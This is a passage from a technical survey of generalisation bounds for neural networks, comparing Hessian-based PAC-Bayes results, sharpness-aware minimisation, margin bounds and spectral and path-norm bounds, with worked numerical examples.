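Balsubramani's Lanczos runs measured 32 eigenvalues for each of 12 networks. The top eigenvalues ranged from 0.3 to 81, and every network had negative eigenvalues, so $(\alpha TH)^{-1}$ was not a valid covariance. With the optimal posterior and the values of $n$ and $s^2$ used above, 32 eigenvalues of 81 would contribute only 0.007 to the bound. If each of the remaining directions had a curvature of just 0.0001, together they would contribute 1.4 and make the bound vacuous. The measured eigenvalues are not enough to determine whether the remaining directions have that much curvature.

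Ranking networks is less demanding than bounding their error, but the results are also mixed. When only the batch size changed, sharper networks had larger generalisation gaps, as the bound would suggest. Across the 12 Wide-ResNet runs, which used different optimisers, the rank correlation between the bound's KL term and the gap was $-0.50$ instead of positive, though the uncertainty interval included zero. The negative sign was due to one optimiser, Lion, whose networks were the flattest but had the largest gaps. They also fitted the training data most closely. Cross-entropy curvature shrinks as training errors shrink, so their flatness may reflect little more than a very low training loss.

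Even if every approximation were made rigorous, the inequality would bound the average error of noisy copies of the network, not the error of the trained network itself. To second order, noise changes the average population loss by $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}$ times the trace of the population loss's Hessian. If that trace is positive, the trained network has a lower population loss than its noisy copies do on average, so the bound also applies to it. But the training data determine only the Hessian of the training loss, so a theorem about the trained network must also control the curvature on unseen examples.

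## Proved Hessian-based bounds for a single trained network

A theorem about the trained network itself has to bound the error of the Taylor approximation and then remove the noise from the weights. Researchers call the second step derandomisation, and the published theorems differ mainly in how they do it.

### Keeping the Taylor remainder

Wang, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Generalization Properties in Neural Networks*, dealt with the approximation error. They assume that the Hessian of the training loss changes at a limited rate near the solution: for any two weight vectors $w$ and $w'$ in a box around it, no eigenvalue of $H(w)-H(w')$ exceeds $\kappa\lVert w-w'\rVert$ in size. They make the assumption only locally because they think it may be unrealistic for all weights of a deep network. Let the loss lie between 0 and 1, and let $u$ be noise that stays inside the box,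 averages to zero and acts independently on each weight. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_u L_D(w+u)\le L_S(w)+\tfrac12\sum_j H_{jj}\,\mathbb{E}u_j^2+\tfrac{\kappa}{6}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert u\rVert^3+\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln(1/\delta)}{\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2n}.$$

The number $\eta$ has to be fixed in advance. At its best value, the last two terms sum to $2\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL}+\ln(1/\delta))/2n}$, so for a given amount of noise they shrink as $1/\sqrt n$.

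With uniform noise, the posterior is a box like Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's. If the prior on weight $j$ is uniform on $[-\tau_j,\tau_j]$ and the smaller posterior box has half-width $\Delta_j$ around the trained value, the KL divergence is $\sum_j\ln(\tau_j/\Delta_j)$. The curvature term is $\sum_j H_{jj}\Delta_j^2/6$, and without the cubic term the best half-width is $\sqrt{3/(\eta H_{jj})}$.

For the noise vector of length 86 in the earlier example, the cubic term is about $106{,}000\,\kappa$, so $\kappa$ must be below one millionth to keep the term under 0.1. Defining $\kappa$ requires no test data because it describes the training loss, but there is no practical way to certify its value over a region in a million dimensions.

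A flatter minimum does not always have a smaller bound. Wang and colleagues trained a five-layer network on 100 points, with weights shared between layers so that it had only two free parameters. The loss had a sharp global minimum and a flatter local minimum where it was slightly higher, and their approximate bound was about the same at both. These results still apply to the perturbed network rather than the trained one.

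### Sharpness-aware minimisation

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) states a theorem about the trained network itself. The paper offers the theorem in support of SAM, a training method that minimises the highest training loss within distance $\rho$ of the weights instead of the loss at the weights. Finding that maximum exactly would take too much computation, so each SAM step computes the gradient, moves the weights a distance $\rho$ uphill along it, computes a second gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This takes about twice the computation of an ordinary step.

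For a network with $P$ weights and a radius $\rho$ fixed in advance, the theorem is roughly

$$L_D(w)\le\max_{\lVert v\rVert\le\rho}L_S(w+v)+\sqrt{\frac{P\ln\!\big(1+\lVert w\rVert^2/\rho^2\big)+4\ln(n/\delta)+\dots}{n-1}},$$

where the dots stand for further logarithmic terms. The proof is a PAC-Bayes argument. Gaussian noise with standard deviation just under $\rho/\sqrt P$ on each weight rarely leaves the ball of radius $\rho$, and inside the ball the average loss cannot exceed the maximum. With the prior centred on zero and the best prior variance, the KL divergence is at most about $\tfrac P2\ln(1+\lVert w\rVert^2/\rho^2)$.

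Foret and colleagues remove the noise from the bound by assuming that adding it does not lower the population loss. This assumption is plausible at the end of a successful training run, but it cannot be confirmed from the training set.

The dependence on $P$ makes the bound nearly useless for large networks. For the small Inception network and 50,000 images, the square root falls below 1 only if $\rho$ is more than 5.7 times the norm of the weight vector, and noise that large would destroy the network's accuracy. With a typical $\rho=0.05$ and weights of norm 20, the square root is about 20, which is no better than the 19 obtained by counting every 32-bit setting of the weights.

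The theorem also gives no reason to prefer worst-case to average-case sharpness. The noise in the proof raises the loss on average by about $\tfrac{\rho^2}{2}$ times the mean eigenvalue of the Hessian. The proof then bounds this average by a maximum, which replaces the mean eigenvalue with the largest one. If a network has a million weights and its Hessian has one eigenvalue of 10 and the rest zero, this overstates the rise by a factor of a million.

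### Letting the noise terms cancel

A calculation can replace the assumption about population loss. Take the linear PAC-Bayes inequality with some $\beta$ below 1 and split the quantity of interest into three differences:

$$L_D(w)-\tfrac1\beta L_S(w)=\big[L_D(w)-\mathbb{E}_QL_D\big]+\big[\mathbb{E}_QL_D-\tfrac1\beta\mathbb{E}_QL_S\big]+\tfrac1\beta\big[\mathbb{E}_QL_S-L_S(w)\big].$$

Write $H_S$ and $H_D$ for the Hessians of the training and population losses. To second order, the first bracket is $-\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{tr}(H_D)$ and the last term is $+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}\mathrm{tr}(H_S)$. If the two traces are nearly equal, most of the curvature cancels and only $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}(\tfrac1\beta-1)\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$ remains. The PAC-Bayes inequality bounds the middle bracket. Choosing the best noise then gives, for a loss between 0 and 1 and a distance $R$ from the centre of the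 prior,

$$L_D(w)\lesssim\frac1\beta\left(L_S(w)+R\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{2n}}\right).$$

With $R=10$, a trace of 100, $n=50{,}000$ and $\beta=10/11$, the second term is 0.35 and the training loss is multiplied by 1.1, compared with 0.89 and 2 in the earlier calculation for noisy copies. The improvement requires a noise variance of 0.035 instead of 0.0045, so the Taylor approximation has to hold for almost eight times the variance.

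Zhang, Li and Ju used this cancellation to prove the fine-tuning bound from the previous section. For a loss between 0 and $C$, the bound's leading term is $\sqrt{C\alpha r^2/n}$, where $\alpha$ is again the largest Hessian trace over the region of radius $r$ and the data distribution. They assume that the loss is twice differentiable in the weights and that its Hessian changes at a bounded rate.

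The maximum over the region comes from the cancellation, which requires the training and population curvature to agree at the trained weights. Because those weights depend on the data, the proof establishes agreement everywhere in the region, using a grid of points fine enough that the Hessian barely changes between neighbours. The number of grid points is exponential in $P$, which leaves a possible error of order $\alpha\sqrt{P/n}$ in the trace. After multiplication by $\sigma^2/2$, this error shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, so it is included in a remainder of order $n^{-3/4}$. But the product need not be small when the network has more weights than examples. With the numbers above and 1.65 million weights, it is about 10, before logarithmic factors.

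### Curvature along the path of fine-tuning

Ju, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees*, use the curvature at the trained weights only, and only in the direction that training moved them. For a network with $L$ layers, let $v_i$ be the change in the weights of layer $i$ since pretraining. Let $H_i^+$ be the Hessian of the loss on one example with respect to that layer's weights, with negative eigenvalues set to zero. With probability at least 0.99,

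$$L_D(w)\le(1+\epsilon)\left(L_S(w)+\sqrt C\,\sum_{i=1}^L\sqrt{\frac{\max_{(x,y)}v_i^\top H_i^+v_i}{n}}\right)+\xi,\qquad \xi=O(n^{-3/4}).$$

Near a minimum with no negative curvature, resetting layer $i$ to its pretrained weights raises the training loss, under the quadratic approximation, by half the average of $v_i^\top H_i^+v_i$ over the training set. The same holds for training from scratch when the layer is reset to its random initial weights.

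The maximum runs over every example the data distribution can produce, so it can't be computed from the training set alone. Ju and colleagues suggest using the union of the training, validation and test sets in practice. But a test set already allows a direct estimate of the population loss, so a bound that needs one can't substitute for it. A single unusual example can also determine the maximum. Suppose the curvature along $v_i$ is 0.1 for 999 of every 1,000 examples and 100 for the remaining one. The average is then 0.2, and using the maximum instead makes the term 22 times larger. Some of this increase looks avoidable, since the proof arrives at the average curvature and replaces it with the maximum only at the end. However, comparing the training and population Hessians still requires some limit on individual examples.

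The theorem also requires activation functions whose first and second derivatives change at a bounded rate. The sigmoid, tanh and GELU qualify, but the ReLU does not because its slope jumps at zero, which rules out many standard image classifiers. The Hessian at a point does not reflect a kink a short distance away. For example, the function $\max(0,w)$ has zero second derivative at $w=-0.01$, but Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 raises its average from 0 to 0.035. Rounding off the kink satisfies the condition formally, but halving the width of the rounded part doubles the largest second derivative and quadruples the largest third derivative, and the remainder $\xi$ depends on both. Ju and colleagues leave ReLU networks to future work, suggesting that the kinks may rarely matter in practice.

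They still tested the Taylor approximation on ReLU networks, by adding noise to ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100. They report relative errors of 0.75% and 2.98%, measured by the residual sum of squares over all noise levels. The overall figure for ResNet-50 obscures a large error at the smallest noise level, where the Hessian predicted a rise in loss of 1.24, three times the measured value. Under the approximation, doubling the standard deviation from 0.01 to 0.02 should quadruple the rise in loss, but the measured rise went from 0.39 to 5.03, a factor of 13. For ResNet-18 the factor was 5.2, much closer to quadratic.

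The proof limits how fast the Hessian can change using a formula that contains the cube of the product of all layer widths and spectral norms (a matrix's spectral norm is the most it can stretch a vector). For a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs, with every spectral norm, input length and smoothness constant set to 1, the formula gives about $10^{28}$. The real rate of change is surely far smaller, but the proof doesn't establish a smaller limit, so $\xi$ has no usable numerical value for a network of ordinary size.

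A more serious problem is the direction of the noise. In the proof, the prior and posterior share one covariance matrix per layer, chosen to minimise the sum of the curvature and KL terms. The minimising covariance puts all the noise along $v_i$, which is why only the curvature in that direction appears in the result. But the prior must be fixed before seeing the data, and $v_i$ depends on the data. Ju and colleagues describe this covariance as unaffected by the randomness of the training set, which does not seem right for a matrix built from $v_i$.

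A lookup table shows how far the leading term can fall below the generalisation gap. Take five million distinct inputs, all equally likely, each with a label of $+1$ or $-1$ set once by a coin toss. The model has one weight per input, outputs that weight, and starts with all weights at zero. Training on 50,000 examples with half the squared error sets the weights of the training inputs to their labels and leaves the others at zero. The training loss is 0 and the population loss is almost 0.5. On any input, $v^\top Hv$ is the square of that input's weight, so it is at most 1. With $C=2$, the leading term is 0.006.

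The leading term is therefore not a bound by itself, and $\xi$ has to cover the gap between it and a valid bound. A weaker version of the result avoids the problem with the prior by using equal noise in all directions within a layer, which replaces $v_i^\top H_i^+v_i$ by $\lVert v_i\rVert^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H_i^+)$. Only the size of the noise then depends on the data, and listing candidate sizes in advance handles that dependence. For the lookup table, this version gives about 1.4, which is vacuous but correct. For a network whose weights moved in a random direction, the two versions would differ by a factor of about $\sqrt P$, or 1,300 for the small Inception network.

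### Derandomisation by margins

For classifiers, margins provide another way to remove the noise. The margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, and a prediction is wrong when its margin is negative. Suppose that, for some threshold $\gamma$, noise changes an example's margin by more than $\gamma/2$ with probability at most $p$. If the trained network gets an example wrong, its noisy copies have a margin below $\gamma/2$ on that example, except with probability $p$. If a noisy copy has a margin below $\gamma/2$ on a training example, the trained network's margin is below $\gamma$, again except with probability $p$. Applying a PAC-Bayes inequality between these two steps bounds the trained network's error by the share of training margins below $\gamma$, plus the KL term and $2p$.

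Banerjee, Chen and Zhou (2020), in *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds*, carried out an argument of this type with noise shaped by the Hessian. Their prior has variance $\sigma^2$ around the initial weights, and the posterior variance of weight $j$ is the smaller of $\sigma^2$ and $1/H_{jj}$. Leaving out constants and some details, the bound on the error rate is

$$\text{(training margins below }\gamma)+\frac1{2n}\left(\sum_{j}\ln\max\{1,\sigma^2H_{jj}\}+\frac{R^2}{\sigma^2}\right)+c_0\,e^{-\min(c_2\gamma^2,\,c_1\gamma)}.$$

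Only weights with curvature above $1/\sigma^2$ contribute to the sum, and Banerjee and colleagues found few such weights in their networks. If the prior variance differs between weights, a weight that has barely moved can have a narrow prior, so its curvature matters little. A weight that has moved far needs a wide prior, so the bound is small only if the loss is flat along that weight.

The exponential term limits the probability that noise changes a margin too much. It does not depend on $n$, so more data cannot reduce it at a given threshold and noise level. With $c_0=1$ and an exponent of 3, for example, the bound never falls below about 5%. A larger $\gamma$ or less noise reduces the term, but a larger $\gamma$ leaves more training examples below the threshold, and less noise increases the KL divergence.

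The noise is also rather strong. Under the quadratic approximation, noise with variance $1/H_{jj}$ raises the cross-entropy by one half for each weight above the curvature threshold, so a hundred such weights raise it by 50. The log-determinant calculation in the previous section used a variance of about $1/(nh_i)$ in steep directions, which makes the rise $n$ times smaller. Every quantity before the exponential term can be computed from the training data, but the informal bound does not specify $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_2$, which determine how much the last term matters.

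The method covers ReLU networks. For any given input, a ReLU network computes the same output as a linear network made of its active connections, and this linear network is smooth in its weights. Noise can change which units are active, so Banerjee and colleagues track the change layer by layer and add an extra margin that depends on the network's depth and the norm of its weights. They use the Hessian of the active linear networks, averaged over the training inputs.

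### Derandomisation by the Jensen gap

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, start from an identity. For a Gaussian posterior $Q$ centred on the trained weights $w$,

$$L_D(w)-L_S(w)=\big[\mathbb{E}_QL_D-\mathbb{E}_QL_S\big]+\Omega,$$
$$\Omega=\big[L_D(w)-\mathbb{E}_QL_D\big]-\big[L_S(w)-\mathbb{E}_QL_S\big].$$

PAC-Bayes bounds the first bracket. Each bracket in $\Omega$ is a Jensen gap, the value of a function at the average weights minus its average value over the noise. To second order,

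$$\Omega\approx\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\big(\mathrm{tr}(H_S)-\mathrm{tr}(H_D)\big).$$

$\Omega$ depends on the difference between training and population curvature, not on the level of either. If $\sigma^2=0.0045$, the training trace is 100 and the population trace is 60, then $\Omega$ is 0.09. If the population trace is instead 150, with the other values unchanged, $\Omega$ is $-0.11$ and the network's generalisation gap is smaller than that of its noisy copies.

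Since the population trace is unknown, Lemire Paquin and colleagues bound $\Omega$ for all weights of norm at most $R$ at once. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random signs attached to the training examples. This complexity depends on how much an example's Jensen gap can vary as the weights change. The gradient of the loss is the loss's slope with respect to the scores times the Jacobian of the scores. Noise can change this gradient by changing the scores, and therefore the slope, or by changing the Jacobian.

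The two effects match the two parts of the Gauss-Newton decomposition. Let $a$ be the greatest slope of the loss with respect to the scores, and $b$ the greatest rate at which that slope changes. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_D(w)\le L_S(w)+\frac{2\sqrt\pi\,R\sigma}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{b^2\mathcal J+a^2\mathcal K}+8\sigma^2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(8/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln(2n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

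Here $\mathcal J$ is roughly the fourth power of the Jacobian's norm, averaged over the training inputs, and $\mathcal K$ is roughly the average squared norm of the scores' Hessians. The product $\sigma^2B$ is an upper bound on the Jensen gap of every example. Every term after the training loss goes to zero as $n$ grows, unlike the exponential term in the margin bound.

With $M=\sqrt{b^2\mathcal J+a^2\mathcal K}$ and a prior centred on zero, and ignoring the term with $B$ and the dependence on $\delta$, the best noise variance is $1/(4\sqrt\pi M)$ and the remaining terms add up to about $2.7R\sqrt{M/n}$. The corresponding expression for noisy copies was $2R\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(H)/n}$. The two are close because $b$ times the squared norm of the Jacobian is an upper limit on the trace of the Gauss-Newton matrix. The new bound applies to the deterministic network, and its training loss term has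 no factor of 2.

$M$ is hard to evaluate because $\mathcal J$ and $\mathcal K$, though they use only training inputs, contain the largest Jacobians and Hessians over all weights in the ball, averaged over noise. For a linear classifier, $\mathcal K$ is zero and a simple formula bounds $\mathcal J$, so the whole bound can be computed if the inputs have a known maximum length. For a network with one hidden layer, Lemire Paquin and colleagues replace each maximum with the largest value seen during training, which gives an estimate instead of a guarantee. The scores must also be twice continuously differentiable in the weights, which again excludes ReLU networks. A separate version of the theorem covers unbounded losses such as the cross-entropy.

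An older compromise is to draw one network from the posterior and bound its error, with high probability over both the training set and the draw. Lemire Paquin and colleagues attribute this approach to Viallard and co-workers (2021). The guarantee applies to a single but noisy network.

### The gap averaged over training sets

All the bounds so far hold with high probability for the training set at hand, whereas information-theoretic bounds limit the average gap over training sets and runs of the algorithm. The basic bound is a multiple of $\sqrt{I/n}$, where the mutual information $I$ measures how much information the final weights contain about the training set. For stochastic gradient descent (SGD), $I$ can be infinite, so the proofs add hypothetical noise to the weights and account for the resulting change in loss.

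Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, found that when they reduced the batch size for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the true gap fell but an earlier bound of this kind rose. Their own bound also shifts the final weights, by an amount that may depend on the training data and on everything else in the run. One of its terms is the cube root of a product of three factors: $1/n$, the average difference between the traces of the training and population Hessians, and a measure of how much the final weights vary between training sets. Variation along flat directions adds little to the last factor. For example, if the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, variances of 0.01 and 1 give a curvature-weighted total of 0.2, while swapping the variances gives about 10.

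In the experiments, however, this term was almost zero, and most of the bound came from another term, the generalisation gap of the trained network minus that of the shifted network. A parameter $\lambda$ controls the shift. When $\lambda$ is large, the shifted weights are close to the average over training runs, which depends very little on any one training set. The shifted network's gap is then near zero, so the term nearly equals the trained network's generalisation gap. Peng and colleagues used $\lambda=10^9$ in their comparison across batch sizes and learning rates, so it isn't surprising that the bound followed the true gap closely. They estimated the population gradients on validation data and describe the need for this data as the bound's main limitation.

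*Flatness After All?* (2025) gives up on an upper limit and estimates the average gap. It measures flatness by a soft rank of the Hessian,

$$\mathrm{rank}_\lambda(H)=\sum_i\frac{h_i}{h_i+\lambda},$$

where $h_i$ are the eigenvalues and $\lambda$ is a positive number (unrelated to the one above). An eigenvalue far above $\lambda$ counts as one and an eigenvalue far below it counts as almost nothing, so making a steep direction steeper hardly changes the result. The idea extends a classical calculation for statistical models with many more examples than weights: if the model is correct, the average gap in log loss is about $P/n$. A penalty of $\tfrac\lambda2\lVert w\rVert^2$ on the weights replaces $P$ by the soft rank.

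The soft rank behaves much like the log-determinant. With $n=50{,}000$ and $\lambda=0.002$ (corresponding to the earlier prior variance of 0.01), the estimated gap is 0.0002 for ten eigenvalues of 10, 0.0002 for ten eigenvalues of 100, and 0.67 for a hundred thousand eigenvalues of 0.001. The log-determinant terms for the same three cases were 0.002, 0.002 and 0.81.

The estimate is accurate for large $n$ if the predicted probabilities are exactly calibrated and the network's errors and confidence are uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs. Calibration means that, for example, predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A network that fits random labels with near certainty is not calibrated. Its cross-entropy curvature on the training set is close to zero, so the estimated gap is also close to zero, but its true error rate is that of guessing. The estimate is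 therefore not a valid upper bound on the gap.

The table compares the results. "Noisy" means that the guarantee covers perturbed copies of the network only.

| Result | Curvature quantity | Main conditions | Rate in $n$ | Network covered | Computable from training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Diagonal of $H$, plus its rate of change | Hessian changes slowly near the solution | $n^{-1/2}$ at fixed noise | Noisy | All but the rate of change $\kappa$ |
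| Foret and colleagues | Highest loss within distance $\rho$ | Noise does not lower the population loss | $\sqrt{P/n}$, up to logarithms | Deterministic | Yes, apart from finding the exact maximum, but the condition cannot be checked |
| Zhang, Li and Ju | Largest trace over a region of weights and the data distribution | Twice-differentiable loss, Hessian changes slowly | $n^{-1/2}$, remainder $n^{-3/4}$ | Deterministic | No |
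| Ju and colleagues | $\sum_i\sqrt{\max v_i^\top H_i^+v_i}$ | Twice-differentiable activations; prior appears to depend on the data | $n^{-1/2}$, remainder $n^{-3/4}$ | Deterministic | No, because of the maximum over the distribution |
| Banerjee and colleagues | $\sum_j\ln\max\{1,\sigma^2H_{jj}\}$ | Classification with margins; ReLU allowed | $n^{-1}$, plus a term that does not shrink | Deterministic | All but the constants in the last term |
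| Lemire Paquin and colleagues | Jacobians and Hessians of the scores, largest over a ball of weights | Smooth loss and smooth network | $n^{-1/2}$ | Deterministic | In principle for linear models; only estimates for networks |
| Peng and colleagues | Training minus population Hessian, and curvature where the weights vary | Smooth loss with limited tails | $n^{-1/3}$ for one term, none stated for the other | Deterministic, on average over training sets | No |
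| *Flatness After All?* | Soft rank of $H$ | Calibrated network, large $n$ | $n^{-1}$ | Deterministic, on average over training sets | Yes, but an estimate and not a bound |

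## How norm-based and margin-based bounds control the same error

Hessian-based proofs have to relate curvature on the training data to curvature on unseen examples. Norm-based bounds avoid this step by using the sizes of the weight matrices to limit how far noise can move the network's output on any input. They then compare that limit with the margins on the training set.

### Margins and the scale of the weights

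The margin loss $L_{S,\gamma}(w)$ is the share of training examples with a margin of at most $\gamma$. With $L_D$ as the population error rate, margin bounds have the general form

$$L_D(w)\le L_{S,\gamma}(w)+\frac{\text{complexity of the weights}}{\gamma\sqrt n}.$$

Raising $\gamma$ shrinks the last term but counts more training examples as mistakes.

A margin is meaningful only relative to the scale of the weights. Multiplying the last layer of a network by 10 makes every margin ten times as large but changes no prediction. If the numerator did not grow too, this rescaling could make the last term arbitrarily small. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) treats normalisation as essential to a valid margin bound for this reason.

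Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, trained the image classifier AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The raw margins of the two networks looked similar, but after division by a measure of weight size, the margins were clearly smaller for the network trained on random labels. The product of the layers' spectral norms kept growing during training after the gap between test and training error levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed that growth. These comparisons support the choice of normalisation, but they don't show that the resulting bound is small.

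### Spectral norms and path norms

Consider a ReLU network with $d$ layers and weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_d$. Write $\lVert W_i\rVert$ for the spectral norm and $\lVert W_i\rVert_{2,1}$ for the sum of the lengths of the units' incoming weight vectors in layer $i$. Let $B$ be the root-mean-square length of the training inputs. Bartlett and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every setting of the weights and every $\gamma>0$ satisfy

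$$L_D(w)\le L_{S,\gamma}(w)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{B\,\mathcal R}{\gamma\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$
$$\mathcal R=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^d\lVert W_i\rVert\Big)\left(\sum_{i=1}^d\Big(\frac{\lVert W_i-M_i\rVert_{2,1}}{\lVert W_i\rVert}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

The $\tilde O$ notation omits constants and logarithmic factors. The $M_i$ are reference matrices chosen before training, such as zero or the initial weights. The network's width appears explicitly only inside a logarithm, but the norms usually grow with width.

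The proof builds a finite list of networks such that every network with norms of a given size gives nearly the same outputs on the training inputs as some network on the list. Replacing each layer's matrix with the corresponding matrix from the listed network introduces a small error, which later layers can amplify by at most the product of their spectral norms. The length of the list then bounds the Rademacher complexity.

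A product of spectral norms multiplies the largest stretch of every layer, even if no input undergoes all of them. A path norm instead multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each route from an input to an output, then adds up these products. For one hidden layer, a common version groups the incoming weights of each hidden unit. If unit $j$ has incoming weights $u_j$ and output weight $a_j$, this path norm is $\sum_j|a_j|\lVert u_j\rVert$. A ReLU unit with incoming weights $u_j$ computes $\lVert u_j\rVert$ times what it would compute if those weights were rescaled to length 1, so the path norm is the total absolute weight that the network puts on such rescaled units. Doubling $u_j$ and halving $a_j$ changes neither the network's output nor the path norm. The Rademacher complexity of these networks is at most $2B/\sqrt n$ times the largest path norm allowed.

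Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, replace $\lVert u_j\rVert$ with the distance that $u_j$ moves during training. For 10,000 hidden units with output weights of 0.01 and incoming weight vectors of length 1 that each move by 0.02, the ordinary path norm is 100, but the version measured from initialisation is 2. Measuring from initialisation introduces a factor that grows with the logarithm of the width and a separate term for the output layer acting on the initial hidden units. Lei and Xie prove that their complexity estimate is the best possible up to a constant, and they report bounds below 1 for networks with far more weights than examples. The theorem allows activations other than the ReLU, but it applies only to networks with one hidden layer.

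### The PAC-Bayes proof of a spectral bound

In *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017) reached a result for deeper networks much like Bartlett and colleagues', with a simpler proof. They add Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every weight and centre a prior of the same variance on zero, so the KL divergence is $\lVert w\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$. They then look for the largest $\sigma$ that keeps changes in the network's output small relative to the margins.

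Suppose that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes every class score by less than $\gamma/4$ on every possible input. Then

$$L_D(w)\le L_{S,\gamma}(w)+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln(6n/\delta)}{n-1}}.$$

The proof discards the noise draws that break the condition. A margin is a difference between two scores, so the remaining draws change it by less than $\gamma/2$, and the margin argument from the previous section applies. The discarded draws carry at most half of the probability, so the KL divergence rises to at most $2(\mathrm{KL}+1)$. Unlike the bound of Banerjee and colleagues, this one leaves no exponential term, but its condition must hold on all inputs at once.

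A perturbation lemma shows how much noise meets the condition. Let $U_i$ be the noise in layer $i$, with $\lVert U_i\rVert\le\lVert W_i\rVert/d$, and let $B$ now be the greatest length of any input. Then

$$\lVert f_{w+u}(x)-f_w(x)\rVert\le e\,B\Big(\prod_{i=1}^d\lVert W_i\rVert\Big)\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\lVert U_i\rVert}{\lVert W_i\rVert}.$$

The proof bounds the error layer by layer. Layer $i$ multiplies the error from earlier layers by at most $\lVert W_i\rVert(1+1/d)$. The noise in layer $i$ adds an error of at most $\lVert U_i\rVert$ times the length of the layer's input, which is at most $B$ times the product of the earlier spectral norms. Over $d$ layers, the product of the factors $(1+1/d)$ is less than $e$.

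In a ReLU network without biases, we can rescale the layers to have the same spectral norm $\beta$ without changing any output. If no layer has more than $h$ units, then with probability at least one half every noise matrix has spectral norm at most $\sigma\sqrt{2h\ln(4dh)}$. Inserting this in the lemma and asking for a change below $\gamma/4$ gives

$$\sigma=\frac{\gamma}{42\,d\,B\,\beta^{d-1}\sqrt{h\ln(4dh)}}.$$

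Because $\beta$ depends on the trained weights, the proof again uses a list of candidate values. Putting $\sigma$ into the KL divergence then gives, apart from a small confidence term,

$$L_D(w)\le L_{S,\gamma}(w)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2d^2h\ln(dh)\,\prod_i\lVert W_i\rVert^2\,\sum_i\lVert W_i\rVert_F^2/\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\gamma^2n}}\right),$$

where $\lVert W_i\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Neyshabur and colleagues note that the final version of Bartlett and colleagues' bound is always at least as good. The two match when all the units in a layer have incoming weights of equal length.

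### Where the proof parts from the Hessian-based ones

Up to the choice of $\sigma$, this is the same calculation as in the Hessian-based proofs. Both use Gaussian noise and the same kind of KL term, and both require the largest noise that does little harm. The Hessian-based proofs estimate the harm as the average rise in loss near the trained weights, $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{tr}(H)$. Neyshabur and colleagues instead use the norms to bound the harm for the worst input and the worst alignment between layers.

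The worst-case calculation covers unseen inputs automatically, needs no smoothness and applies to the trained ReLU network itself. Anyone who knows the weights and the greatest input length can evaluate the result. The main drawback is the size of the bound. A much smaller one, which Lemire Paquin and colleagues point out, is that the margin loss is a step function, so gradient-based training cannot minimise it directly.

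For a network with ten layers, each with spectral norm 2, inputs of length 1 and a margin of 1, the product of the norms is 1,024. Dividing this by $\sqrt{n}$ with $n=50{,}000$ gives about 4.6, so the bound is vacuous even before its other factors are included.

Suppose every layer has 100 inputs and 100 units, with independent Gaussian weights of standard deviation 0.1. Each matrix then has a spectral norm close to 2. The formula allows noise with a standard deviation of $1.6\times10^{-7}$, about one six-hundred-thousandth of a typical weight, and the bound is 2.5 million. Setting all constants to 1 and dropping logarithms reduces both spectral bounds to 7,200. Counting weights gives a corresponding bound of $\sqrt{d^2h^2/n}$, or 4.5. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that their bound cannot improve on counting for unstructured random matrices. It can improve on counting only if the weights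 have structure, such as low rank, and the product of norms is small relative to the margin.

The product is pessimistic for these same random matrices. Each can double the length of a vector pointing in one particular direction, but on average it leaves the squared length of a fixed vector unchanged. An input would grow 1,024-fold only if the vector entering each of the ten layers pointed in the direction that layer stretches most.

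Shaping the noise does not remove the factor of 1,024. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses noise with covariance proportional to $(I+cA^\top A)^{-1}$, where $c$ is a positive number and the matrix $A$ describes how sensitive the outputs are to each direction in weight space. This is the posterior of the log-determinant calculation with $A^\top A$ in place of the Hessian. But $A$ has to limit the change in output on every input, so Yi and colleagues build it from products of layer norms, and the factor remains. Their general bound is also looser because it replaces $h\ln(dh)$ with $h^2$, which raises that term from 690 to 10,000 in the example. A low-rank version reduces the term to the number of classes, but it requires the outputs to be sensitive to only that many directions in each layer, and to the same ones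 for all inputs. An ordinary fully connected network does not guarantee this.

### Replacing worst-case norms with measurements on the data

Known lower bounds on Rademacher complexity show that the product is unavoidable for a class of networks defined by its norms alone. Several researchers have therefore replaced the norms with quantities measured on the training data.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, injected noise into the layers of VGG-19, a deep image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The noise started at 10% of the length of a layer's input, and its relative size fell rapidly as it passed through the later layers. They measure this stability by a layer's cushion,

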